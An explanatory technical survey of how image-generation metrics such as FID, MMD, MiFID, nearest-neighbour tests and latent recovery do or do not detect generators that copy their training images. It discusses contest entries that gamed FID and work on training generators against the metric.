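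Stein and colleagues tested only images of things that people can readily identify, and left open whether DINOv2 would suit medical images. Pretraining the encoder on medical images may not help. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) cites a finding by Woodland and colleagues that a network pretrained on radiology images agreed less well with human judgements of realism than one pretrained on ImageNet. In *HistoFID*, the choice of encoder also changed the results of evaluations on tissue images, so relying on a distance computed with one encoder without checking others is risky there too.

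### Agreement with people and the detection of copies

Human judgements of realism can't show whether a generator has copied its training images. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, a generator that only reproduced its training images would have had an expected human error rate of 50%, the best possible, because all its images would have been real photographs. Choosing an encoder because it agrees with these judgements therefore doesn't select for the ability to recognise copies.

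CLIP's training may select against the features needed to detect copying. Suppose one generator reproduces a training photograph of a spaniel on a lawn, while another produces a new spaniel on a similar lawn. The same caption fits both pictures, so training CLIP to match images with captions does little to separate them. Detecting the copy requires an encoder that places it closer to the training photograph than the new picture is.

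DINOv2 learns to ignore differences between views of the same image, which should help it match a cropped or slightly altered copy to its original. But the ignored details could be the only evidence that two similar spaniels are different dogs. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) speculates that DINOv2 preserves subtler differences between images than CLIP does because it learned from images alone.

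MAE preserves more pixel-level detail and also agreed well with people, so a network doesn't always have to discard such detail to match human judgement. However, sensitivity to pixels could make a near-copy with different shading look like a new image. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used SSCD, a network designed for copy detection, to remove duplicates from their dataset, and kept DINOv2 for scoring generators.

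## What score does a generator earn by copying its training images?

When the reference set is the training set, as it usually is, a memoriser earns a nearly perfect score.

### The memoriser's score

The memoriser's output has the same distribution as the reference set, so FID, MMD and every other distance between the two distributions are zero. This holds for any encoder, because an exact copy has the same features as its original.

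In practice, sampling error raises the FID slightly. Chen's figures imply that a generator that memorised ImageNet or CIFAR-10 would score about 0.5 with 50,000 images.

A memoriser gets a very slightly better KID than a perfect generator. The KID estimator leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, but a memoriser sometimes draws the same training image twice, and its images sometimes match a reference image exactly. Let $S$ be the average similarity of a training image to itself, $B$ the average similarity of two different training images, and $n$ the size of the training set. The memoriser's KID averages $-(S-B)/n$, compared with zero for a perfect generator. With tens of thousands of training images, the difference is too small to matter.

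A generator can get a good score by storing part of the training set. By Chen's figures, one that stored 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and returned them at random would have an FID of around 5. BigGAN scored 14.73 on CIFAR-10 in the paper that introduced it, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). The comparison is rough, because different software can give different FIDs for the same images.

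*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) studies models trained on only 4,096 CelebA faces. It treats FID as a secondary measure because a model can improve its score by reproducing reference images.

### How contestants copied

Entrants exploited this weakness in a public machine-learning contest on Kaggle, which Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021) analysed in *On Training Sample Memorization*. They received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs and had to write programs that generated 10,000 dog pictures, each 64 × 64 pixels. Each program could run for up to nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, so it couldn't download pretrained networks or extra photographs. The top five teams won $2,000 each. Over two months, 924 teams submitted more than 11,000 models.

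The organisers expected copying and scored the entries with a version of FID that penalised it. They also read the code of the 1,000 top-ranked submissions, where they found four methods of copying:

- Some programs simply cropped, warped or blended the training photographs, or added noise to them.
- Others passed the photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The slight loss of detail helped the copies to avoid the penalty.
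- A third group trained a network to return a particular photograph for each of a list of numbered inputs.
- The most elaborate programs did the same thing with a GAN. They first trained the discriminator on the training photographs alone, so that it learned to recognise only those. They then froze it and trained the generator to satisfy it, with a separate input for each photograph.

The copying programs had the lowest FIDs. Entrants argued for a long time over whether to allow the memorising GANs, and the organisers eventually banned them.

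The contest also tested how much the encoder matters. The public leaderboard used Inception-v3, while the final ranking used NASNet, another network trained on ImageNet, and added dog photographs from other sources. The FID ranks of 500 legitimate models differed by an average of 95 places between the two rankings, and only one model was in the top five of both.

### Do better models copy more?

Bai and colleagues also looked for unintentional copying. For each of the 500 legitimate models, they used the encoder's features to measure the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image. Models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training photographs, with a correlation between distance and FID above 0.95 for both encoders. Bai and colleagues concluded that unintentional memorisation is a serious and possibly widespread problem.

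They acknowledge that any good generator should show some correlation, because a model that has learned what dogs look like will produce pictures close to dog photographs in general, including those it trained on. They suspect that this doesn't fully explain the correlation, because it remained high among the top 100 submissions, where they say people could barely see differences in quality. However, in their appendix they show samples from ranks 1 to 100 and describe the quality as visibly declining.

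The correlation is weak evidence of copying. Both measurements use the same features, so any fault that moves generated images away from real photographs tends to increase both. Bai and colleagues don't report the distance to dog photographs that the models had never trained on, which would have been a useful control. If images from better models were also closer to those photographs, and by the same amount, better image quality would be enough to explain the correlation.

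### MiFID, an FID with a penalty for copying

The contest's score was the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID). Its calculation has three steps.

1. For each generated image, find the training image whose features are closest by cosine distance. This distance is 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.
2. Average these smallest distances over all generated images. For a generated set $G$ and a training set $T$, the average is

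$$s = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\,\min_{t\in T}\left(1-\frac{|g\cdot t|}{\|g\|\,\|t\|}\right).$$

3. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, divide the FID by $s$, plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Otherwise, leave the FID unchanged.

The penalty starts abruptly. TorchMetrics' *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)* lists a default threshold of 0.1. With that threshold, a generator with an FID of 20 and an average distance of 0.11 keeps its score of 20. At a distance of 0.09 its score becomes 222, and at 0.01 it becomes 2,000.

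Bai and colleagues chose their threshold after the contest ended. They roughly labelled a sample of submissions as legitimate or copying and looked for the distance that best separated the two. They used NASNet for the final ranking because it separated the two groups more widely than the other encoders they tried.

The groups of legitimate and copying models still overlapped slightly. The penalty was applied to some legitimate models, whose makers could appeal, and missed some copying ones, which the organisers had to find by reading code. MiFID cut the time this review took to about a fifth.

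MiFID can also fail to penalise a generator that copies only some of the time, because it depends on an average distance. Suppose half of a generator's images are exact copies, with a distance of 0, and the other half are new, with a distance of 0.25. The average is 0.125, so a threshold of 0.1 gives no penalty. MiFID is most likely to penalise a generator that doesn't copy on datasets of very similar images, such as centred faces, where a new image may lie close to some training image by chance.

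MiFID can fail to penalize even complete copying. A generator that returned every training image exactly once would have an FID of zero, and dividing that by a small number to get MiFID still gives zero. The contest avoided this case by asking for fewer images than the training set contained. Bai and colleagues recommend MiFID for screening contest entries but say it isn't a general replacement for FID.

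### Training a generator to lower its FID

A generator can also lower its FID by training on the score itself. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) added FID to the training objective of three GANs and lowered the validation FID of all three. For one GAN trained on ImageNet, validation FID fell from 129 to 98.

A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but each training step uses far fewer. Yang and colleagues found that training a generator, pMF-B, on FID computed from one batch of 1,024 images worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. They instead kept running averages of the features' means and second moments, so that the estimate also reflected earlier batches, and used only the current batch to adjust the generator. With this change, pMF-B reached an FID of 0.81 and a larger generator reached 0.72, both lower than the 1.68 scored by ImageNet's validation photographs.

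The improvement was much smaller with other encoders. The table shows the Fréchet distance between pMF-B's images and the training photographs, divided by the distance between the validation and training photographs. A value below 1 means that the generated images are closer to the training set than the validation photographs are.

| Encoder | Before training on FID | After training on FID |
|---|---|---|
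| Inception-v3 | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP2 | 31.03 | 26.02 |

Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images from the same class, collecting 2,929 votes. They tested generators trained on Inception-v3, SigLIP2 and MAE together. People preferred these generators' images to those from the original generators, but they preferred real validation photographs to images from even the best generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

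Training too aggressively on Inception-based scores can make images visibly worse. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for the validation photographs. Its FID was 2.09, still better than pMF-B's original score, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

### Can copying explain a score better than real photographs?

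Replacing a share $c$ of a generator's images with random training images would shrink the differences in mean and covariance to about $1-c$ of their original size. The Fréchet distance is roughly quadratic in these differences when they are small, so it would fall to about $(1-c)^2$ of its original value. About half of pMF-B's images would have to become copies for copying alone to lower its FID from 3.31 to 0.81.

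Those copies would also match their originals under every other encoder, so the other distances should fall by about three quarters too. But the DINOv2 distance fell by only 26% and the CLIP distance by 10%. Copying on this scale would fit the results only if the remaining images had become much worse, but Yang and colleagues found that the samples looked better after training.

Training on FID also gives the generator little chance to learn new copies. Yang and colleagues used no real images at this stage, only the means and covariances of the training images' features. With Inception-v3, these are about 2.1 million numbers for 1.28 million photographs. That is fewer than two per photograph, too few to describe individual pictures.

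The original generator had trained on the photographs, so it might already have produced some copies, but a small number would barely affect the score. By the same calculation, replacing 0.5% of a generator's images with training images would lower its FID by about 1%, and near-copies make up less than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's output.

### Matching the statistics directly

The most likely explanation for the low scores is that the generators learned to match the means and covariances of real photographs without matching everything else about them. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily this can happen. They left pMF-B unchanged and added to all its images a single noise pattern, learned only to minimise FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Copying can't explain the drop, because adding the same pattern to every image can't turn the images into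 copies of different training photographs.

Gao and colleagues observed a similar effect, which they call "Fréchet hacking", when they trained another generator on FID. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception-v3 distance fell by 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

A stronger encoder doesn't remove the problem. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator with an MMD on DINOv2 features alone and scored it with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions along many individual directions. The ratio of the generated images' distance from the training photographs to the validation photographs' distance from them fell from 1.81 to 1.01. Generated lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but generated typewriters still had implausible keyboards.

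Automatic predictors of human preference may not settle the matter either. PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, scored images from Feng and colleagues' final generator higher than held-out real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons. Feng and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same comparison, so this result doesn't show that the generated images look better than photographs.

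### Why the validation photographs score only 1.68

Sampling error adds about 0.5 to an FID computed from 50,000 images, so 0.72 is close to the best score we can expect from a generator. The validation photographs have an FID well above that.

Class balance probably explains little of this gap. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the mix of classes can affect FID, and ImageNet's training classes differ somewhat in size. But Yang and colleagues generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, and the validation set also has 50 photographs per class, so balance gives the generators no advantage over the validation set.

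More importantly, Inception-v3 was trained to classify the training photographs but never saw the validation photographs during training. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (the BigGAN paper) measured an Inception Score of 377 for the training photographs and 234 for the validation photographs at 256 pixels, and attributes the difference to the network's greater confidence about images it trained on.

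FID uses features computed just before the class scores, so this familiarity probably raises the validation photographs' FID too. A generator trained to match the training images' features can learn to produce the same effect. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on FID, its Inception Score rose from 255 to 295, further above that of the validation photographs. Inception Scores can't be converted into FID, so we don't know how much this effect changes the validation photographs' FID of 1.68.

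Yang and colleagues' results with other encoders fit this explanation. Some generators that had never trained on a Fréchet distance came closer to the training set than the validation photographs did, but only with Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-v2, which had both learned from the labels of ImageNet's training photographs. With DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, these generators all had Fréchet distances more than twice that of the validation photographs.

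If a generator scores better than held-out photographs, the features of its images therefore have a mean and covariance closer to those of one particular set of photographs. This doesn't mean that its images are better than real photographs, or that it copied its training images.

### Has anyone checked for copies?

Yang and colleagues do not report searching their generated images for copies. Their comparison across encoders makes large-scale copying unlikely but can't rule out a small number of copies.

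Feng and colleagues do not report a copy check among their main results either. They average distances over 14 encoders to make the score harder to exploit, but they still use the training photographs as the reference set. A generator that copied those photographs should do at least as well as the validation photographs with every encoder. Their best generator averaged 1.30 times the validation photographs' distance, so its score alone gives no reason to suspect widespread copying.

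Checking for copies matters more with medical images, where a copy could expose a patient's scan. Marshall, Xu and colleagues applied the same training method to liver and brain scans in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026). On one liver dataset, KID fell from 0.102 to 0.053 and CMMD from 0.59 to 0.19. They also tested whether the generated images helped another network outline tumours in new patients, but they report no search for copies.

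That dataset had only about 13,250 training images from 100 patients. With Inception-v3 features, the means and covariances would contain about 160 numbers per image, compared with fewer than two for ImageNet, so the argument that these statistics are too coarse to describe individual images is weaker for this dataset.

*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) directly checked a different ImageNet generator for copying. It removed duplicates from the training set, then applied the nearest-neighbour rule to images in a compressed representation. It flagged a generated image if the second-nearest training image was more than 1.82 times as far away as the nearest, a looser threshold than the usual factor of three. Few images met this condition, but the paper cautions that the test can't rule out memorisation.

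## Does scoring against held-out images expose the copying?

A generator that has memorised its training set scores almost perfectly when that set is also the reference set. Scoring it again against held-out images can expose the copying, because the second score is worse on average. But the difference shrinks as the training set grows, and with tens of thousands of training images it can be smaller than the errors in the scores.

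### The memoriser's gap under MMD

In the formula for the squared MMD, replacing training images with held-out ones doesn't change the expected similarity within either set, because both reference sets contain real images from the same source. Only the average similarity between generated and reference images differs, so for any generator the expected generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = 2\,\big(\text{average similarity to training images} - \text{average similarity to held-out images}\big).$$

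Let $a$ be the average similarity of a real image to itself, $\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y)$, and let $b$ be the average similarity of two independent real images, $\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')$. Suppose a memoriser has stored $n$ training images. If we compare one of its outputs with a randomly chosen training image, the two are the same image with probability $1/n$. Their average similarity is therefore

$$\frac{a}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)b = b + \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

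The average similarity of an output to a held-out image is just $b$, so the gap is $2(a-b)/n$.

We can also work out the two scores separately. Two independent outputs are the same training image with probability $1/n$, so the average similarity within the generated set is also $b + (a-b)/n$. Within the reference set it is $b$, because the unbiased estimator leaves out comparisons of an image with itself. This gives

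$$\text{training score} = \Big(b+\frac{a-b}{n}\Big) + b - 2\Big(b+\frac{a-b}{n}\Big) = -\frac{a-b}{n},$$

$$\text{held-out score} = \Big(b+\frac{a-b}{n}\Big) + b - 2b = \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

A perfect generator that has copied nothing has an expected score of zero in both cases.

With a Gaussian kernel, $a$ is 1 and $b$ lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed $2/n$. This limit is 0.2 for a memoriser of 10 images, 0.001 for 2,000 and 0.00004 for 50,000. In CMMD, every similarity lies between 0.98 and 1, so the gap is at most $0.04/n$. KID's cubic kernel can exceed 1, but its gap also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

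The gap is small because a copy matches only one of the $n$ training images, and the average gives all $n$ equal weight. The copy is no more similar to the other training images than a new photograph would be. If only a share $c$ of the outputs are copies and the rest are new, the gap falls to $2c(a-b)/n$.

A narrower kernel lowers $b$, which raises the gap toward its upper limit of $2/n$. It also makes near-copies harder to detect, because it lowers the similarity between a near-copy and its original.

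### The memoriser's gap under FID

FID behaves the same way. A memoriser's outputs have the mean and covariance of the $n$ photographs it stored, so it scores about as well against held-out images as $n$ real photographs would. In Chen's measurements, each independent set of $n$ real images adds about $24{,}500/n$ to the FID. A memoriser of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would therefore have a true FID of only about 0.5 from the distribution the photographs came from.

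Suppose we score 50,000 generated images against 10,000 test images, and then against 10,000 randomly chosen training images. The expected FIDs are roughly:

| Generator | Against training images | Against test images |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, copies nothing | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Memoriser | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The memoriser's held-out score is the sum of 0.5 from the limited number of stored photographs, 0.5 from the random choice of outputs, and 2.45 from the limited number of test images. Its training score is lower because the 10,000 reference images are among the stored photographs.

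A held-out FID alone doesn't expose this memoriser. The memoriser's score is only 0.5 worse than a perfect generator's, so it would score better than any non-copying generator whose true FID is above about 0.5.

The gap of about 1.0, which complete memorisation produces when the reference sets are equal in size, is more informative but easy to measure incorrectly. Because of the estimator bias discussed earlier, scoring against all 50,000 training images and only 10,000 test images produces a gap of about 2 without any copying.

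In general, the FID gap for a memoriser is about $49{,}000/n$. The table compares it with the largest possible gap under a Gaussian MMD.

| Stored images | Largest gap in squared MMD | Approximate gap in FID |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 24 |
| 50,000 | 0.00004 | 1.0 |
| 180,000 | 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| 1,280,000 | 0.000002 | 0.04 |

The last row is for ImageNet, where Inception-v3's features differ between the training and validation photographs, probably in part because the network was trained on the training photographs. After subtracting sampling error, the FID between the two sets is still about 1.2, around thirty times the gap in the table. A generator that reproduces the feature statistics of the training images can therefore show a large FID gap on ImageNet without having copied any of them.

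To interpret a published FID, readers also need to know which images were in the reference set. According to *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, many papers don't report whether the reference images came from the training, validation or test set.

### A simulation with real photographs

Xu and colleagues tested the gap by simulating the copying. In place of a generator's output, they used a mix of real photographs, some from the training images that served as the reference set and the rest from a held-out set. They gradually increased the share taken from the training images and computed each score against the training images and against a second held-out set.

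The gap grew with the overlap for MMD, FID, the full Wasserstein distance and a nearest-neighbour test, but not for the Inception Score, which ignores the real images. FID can therefore detect overfitting, as Woodland and colleagues claim, but only through this gap.

The simulation made copying easier to detect than it usually is. At full overlap, all 2,000 references had an exact copy among the 2,000 scored images. If a generator had memorised all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 2,000 of its outputs would match only about 80 of 2,000 randomly chosen references.

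The scored images were also all real photographs, so they had no faults besides copying. Xu and colleagues plotted the MMD gap after dividing it by the tiny MMD between two sets of real images. The gap would be much harder to see next to the score of an actual GAN.

In another of their comparisons, 2,000 real images had an MMD of 0.019 from the held-out images, while four GANs scored between 0.194 and 0.270. These values appear to be unsquared, because the squared estimate for two sets of 2,000 real images should average no more than 0.001. The best GAN's squared score is about 0.038, and the largest possible gap for a memoriser of 2,000 images is 0.001, less than 3% of that.

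### The nearest-neighbour test

The nearest-neighbour (1-NN) test compares each image with its closest match instead of averaging over all pairs. It mixes equal numbers of real and generated images, finds the nearest other image to each one in feature space, and assigns each image the label of that neighbour, "real" or "generated". The score is the share of images labelled correctly.

If the two distributions are very different, an image's nearest neighbour almost always has the same label, real or generated, so the accuracy is close to 100%. If the distributions are identical, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to have either label, and the accuracy is about 50%.

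Copying pushes the accuracy below 50%. The nearest neighbour of a copied photograph is its copy, at a distance of zero, and the copy has the opposite label. So the guess is wrong for the photograph and usually for the copy too. If the generated set contained exactly one copy of every real image, the accuracy would be 0%.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy separately for real and generated images. For DCGAN, it was 76% on real images and 89% on generated ones, a difference they attribute to mode collapse. The generated images cluster tightly, so their nearest neighbours are usually other generated images, while some real images lie closer to one of these clusters than to any other real image.

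A generator that copies some training images and makes other, unrealistic ones could score near 50% accuracy and appear to match the real distribution, because copies lower the accuracy while unrealistic images raise it. Comparing the accuracy on training images with the accuracy on held-out images helps reveal the copying, since copying lowers only the training accuracy.

The test can detect fairly small amounts of copying if the reference set contains the originals. Suppose a GAN like this DCGAN had trained on only 2,000 images, and a tenth of its outputs were exact copies. We would expect the test's overall accuracy against those 2,000 images to fall from 82.5% to about 75%. The random error would be about one percentage point, so the drop should be visible. The gap in squared MMD would be at most 0.0001.

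### Did the GANs overfit?

Xu and colleagues then looked for overfitting in real generators. They trained two early GANs, DCGAN and WGAN, on sets of about 180,000, 2,000 and 10 CelebA face images, setting aside 20,000 images for validation. They computed the MMD and the 1-NN accuracy throughout training, each time comparing 2,000 generated images with 2,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. They didn't report FID for these runs.

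With 2,000 or 180,000 training images, both scores were almost the same on the training and validation images. With 10, both were clearly worse on the validation images. Xu and colleagues concluded that, contrary to a widespread belief, GANs don't overfit unless they have very few training images. They also mention that even 50 images were hard for GANs to memorise.

The result for 10 images matches the formula. The 2,000 training references must have included many repeats. These repeats raise a memoriser's training score to about zero and halve the gap, which could still be as large as 0.1 in squared MMD.

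The result for 2,000 images is good evidence against widespread copying, mainly because of the 1-NN test. If a generator only reproduced its training images, its 2,000 outputs would include copies of about 63% of them, and the test would misclassify every training image that had been copied. Even if only a tenth of the outputs were copies, there should have been a visible difference.

The lack of a gap with 180,000 images is very weak evidence against copying, because both tests would have missed even complete memorisation. Suppose a generator had memorised the entire training set and returned images from it at random. Its 2,000 outputs would match only about 22 of the 2,000 sampled references. This would lower the 1-NN accuracy from 50% to about 49.4%, a change smaller than the random error, and the squared MMD gap would be at most 0.00001.

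The GANs' poor scores are better evidence against pure memorisation than the missing gap. A model that returned only training images would have had an MMD close to the 0.019 that Xu and colleagues measured for real images. If their CelebA models scored near the 0.2 of the GANs in the separate comparison, they weren't returning only training images, though some of their outputs could still have been copies.

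Other work suggests that GANs trained on few images tend to produce worse images rather than copies. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on points from three Gaussian clusters generated points further from the training points when the training set was smaller. One suggested reason is that the discriminator memorises a small training set and can then easily reject every generated sample, which gives the generator less useful feedback.

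### Searching for the input that reproduces an image

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, used a different test and found memorisation that FID missed. Their test, latent recovery, starts from a real image and searches for the generator input that comes closest to reproducing it. For a generator $G$ and a real image $y$, the search looks for

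$$z^\star(y) = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - y\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the input noise and the distance is the squared difference between pixels. The search starts from a random input and improves it step by step, usually in about 50 steps.

The remaining difference between $G(z^\star)$ and $y$ is the recovery error. Webster and colleagues computed it for many training and validation images. A generator that has learned faces in general should reproduce both groups equally well, while one that has memorised its training images should reproduce them much more accurately than the validation images.

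They summarised the difference in two ways. The first is the median error on validation images minus the median error on training images, as a percentage of the validation median. The second is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two full distributions of errors. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if both groups came from the same distribution, and they treated a value below 1% as evidence of overfitting.

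They found the clearest memorisation in generators trained by Generative Latent Optimization (GLO). This method assigns a fixed random input to each training photograph and trains the network to reproduce the photograph from that input, without a discriminator. The table shows results for faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. PGGAN and MESCH were among the best GANs of the time.

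| Generator | Training images | Difference in median error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 128 | 97% | below 0.0001 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% | below 0.0001 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | below 0.0001 |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| MESCH | 26,000 | 0.7% | 0.46 |

The test found memorisation in GLO with up to 8,192 training images, but not in any of the three pure GANs. It also found memorisation in CycleGAN, which translates one kind of image into another and back, and combines a discriminator with a penalty for failing to reconstruct the original image. With 4,096 training images, CycleGAN's difference in median error was still 26%. Webster and colleagues couldn't train the pure GANs well on such small datasets, so the results don't show how those GANs would behave with a few hundred images.

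### Why FID missed what latent recovery found

Webster and colleagues also computed FID for the GLO generators, once against the training images and once against the validation images, but the two scores didn't reveal the memorisation. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' simulation, in which the FID gap grew steadily with copying.

The two experiments probably involve different kinds of memorisation. In the simulation, the copies were among the scored images. A GLO generator learns to reproduce its training images from particular inputs, but FID scores the images it produces from fresh random inputs. When inputs have many dimensions, a random one is very unlikely to fall close to any of the inputs used in training. The generator can therefore store a photograph almost perfectly and hardly ever output it. Latent recovery still finds the photograph because it searches for the input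 that produces it.

By Chen's figures, a generator that returned 1,024 training images at random would have an FID gap of several tens of points. Those figures come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rather than faces, but a gap anywhere near that size would have been obvious. Its absence suggests that the GLO generators weren't returning their training images when sampled at random.

FID and MMD are computed from a generator's outputs, so neither can detect images that it stores but almost never produces. This limitation matters more for privacy than for judging a batch of generated images, because anyone who has the network could search it for the stored images.

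Neither paper found overfitting in a GAN trained on thousands of images. Latent recovery makes this finding more convincing for larger training sets because it compares the generator with specific training images, and so doesn't depend on a copy and its original both appearing in small random samples.

Latent recovery has its own limitations:

- It requires access to the network itself, while FID and MMD need only its images.
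- The search can fail. For a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, it couldn't even reproduce images that the same network had generated. For MESCH, the success rate on training images rose from 68% to 98% when Webster and colleagues restarted the search ten times.
- It can miss memorisation of a small share of the training set. If a generator had stored only 1% of its training images, the median error would hardly change, and the largest difference between the two error distributions would be about one percentage point.

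Webster and colleagues themselves doubt that the test detects every kind of copying. When they trained MESCH on pictures of towers, the Eiffel Tower was clearly recognisable in its output. A generator can reproduce a specific object from its training data without reproducing any one photograph of it.

### When validation loss rises but FID improves

For diffusion models, we can also check for overfitting by computing the training loss on held-out images. The network receives a noisy image and predicts the added noise, and the loss is the average squared error of its prediction. If the loss keeps falling on training images but rises on held-out ones, the network is overfitting.

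Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, tracked the loss and FID while training a diffusion model on microscope images of plankton. The training set had 400 images for each of 70 classes, including some flipped, rotated or brightened versions of the same originals. The validation set had up to 50 unaltered images per class. They computed a held-out FID by comparing 10,000 generated images with the validation set.

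The validation loss reached its minimum at around epoch 100 of 250 and then rose slowly, while the training loss kept falling. FID improved until the end. The network's internal features became less useful over the same period. A simple classifier correctly identified 92.4% of test images when trained on features from the network with the lowest validation loss, but only 88.1% when trained on features from a later, overfitted version with a better FID.

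Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues explain that the training and validation images have very similar distributions, so a generator that memorises the statistics of the training images also moves closer to the validation images. Chen's figures support this, since they imply that a memoriser of 28,000 distinct images would have a true FID of only about 0.9. If the model's other faults added more than that to its FID at epoch 100, its held-out FID could keep improving until memorisation was complete.

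This doesn't show that the plankton model was producing copies. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues didn't report searching for them, and validation loss can rise well before any copying occurs. They also didn't report FID against the training images, so we can't tell whether a gap between the two scores was growing while the held-out score improved.

### When diffusion models begin to copy

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured copying directly during training. They trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, in greyscale at 32×32 pixels. At 40 points in each run, they computed FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images. They identified copies using the nearest-neighbour rule described earlier, with its usual threshold of one third.

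FID fell to its minimum by about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images, and then levelled off. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the models produced good new faces. A larger training set gave researchers more time to stop before copying began, but the held-out FID did not indicate when copying was about to begin.

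Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 512 images, using the whole training set at every step so that the model saw each image equally often regardless of the set's size. Copying still started later with more images, so the delay does not depend only on how often the model sees each image.

They attribute this to neural networks learning smooth functions first. To reproduce its training images, a diffusion model has to pull each slightly noisy picture towards one particular photograph. The function that does this changes abruptly as its input changes, and it takes longer to learn when there are more training photographs. The model first learns a smoother function that produces new faces. Wider networks started producing new faces sooner, and also started copying sooner.

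The training and test losses were almost identical at first, then separated some time before copies appeared. The number of steps before they separated also grew in proportion to the size of the training set. Anyone training a diffusion model can therefore use the gap between the losses as an early warning of copying, but the loss isn't available for a GAN or for a model known only through its images.

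Bonnaire and colleagues also trained a small model on eight-dimensional data drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. Because they knew the true distribution, they could estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the model's output. The divergence fell almost to zero, then began to rise when copying started. A measure that compares a model with the exact distribution can therefore detect this kind of overfitting. FID compares only means and covariances, which copying leaves almost unchanged unless the training set is small.

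Held-out FID may fail to detect a memoriser even when there are only 1,024 training images. The model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies after 190,000 steps, when its test FID was 35.1. After 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its outputs were copies. By Chen's figures, a generator that only returned the 1,024 training faces would score about 29 against the same number of test images, and possibly less, because small greyscale faces vary less than the photographs Chen used. If so, selecting by held-out FID would favour this complete memoriser over the model that produced only new faces.

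## Can pretrained features tell a copy from a new image?

FID and MMD can miss copies because they average over many images, as the previous section showed. A score can also miss copies if the encoder places them no closer to their originals than new images are. Looking at images one at a time reduces the averaging problem, but only a different encoder will help if the features don't separate copies from new images.

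Exact copies have the same features as their originals under any encoder, so the doubt concerns near-copies.

### Comparing copies with unseen photographs

To test an encoder, we would measure how far known near-copies are from their originals, and how far held-out photographs are from their nearest training images. We need the held-out photographs because a new picture of a spaniel will be fairly close to some training picture of a spaniel by chance. If almost all the copies are closer than almost all the held-out photographs, the features can identify copies.

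When copying is rare, even a small overlap can make most flagged images false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of a generator's images are near-copies and a distance threshold catches all of them. If it also flags 1% of the new images, two thirds of the flagged images are false alarms. To reduce that share to a tenth, the threshold could flag only about one new image in 1,800.

### The C_T test

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test measures the distance from each generated image and each held-out image to the nearest training image. Then, across all pairs of one generated and one held-out image, it counts how often the generated image is farther from the training set. This should happen in about half of the pairs for a perfect generator, and less often for a generator that copies.

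With $m$ generated images, $n$ held-out images and a count of $U$, the test computes

$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

For a perfect generator, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so chance alone would almost never produce a value below −5. With 1,000 images of each kind, a generator whose images are farther away in only 40% of pairs gets a $Z$ of −7.7. A large positive value means the generated images lie unusually far from the training set, which Meehan and colleagues call underfitting.

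A generator can copy some kinds of image and produce poor versions of others, and the two effects then cancel. To prevent this, the test divides the feature space into cells by clustering the training images, computes $Z$ in each cell, and averages the results to get $C_T$. When Meehan and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder (a generator that decodes images from random codes) on handwritten digits, $Z$ was −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another.

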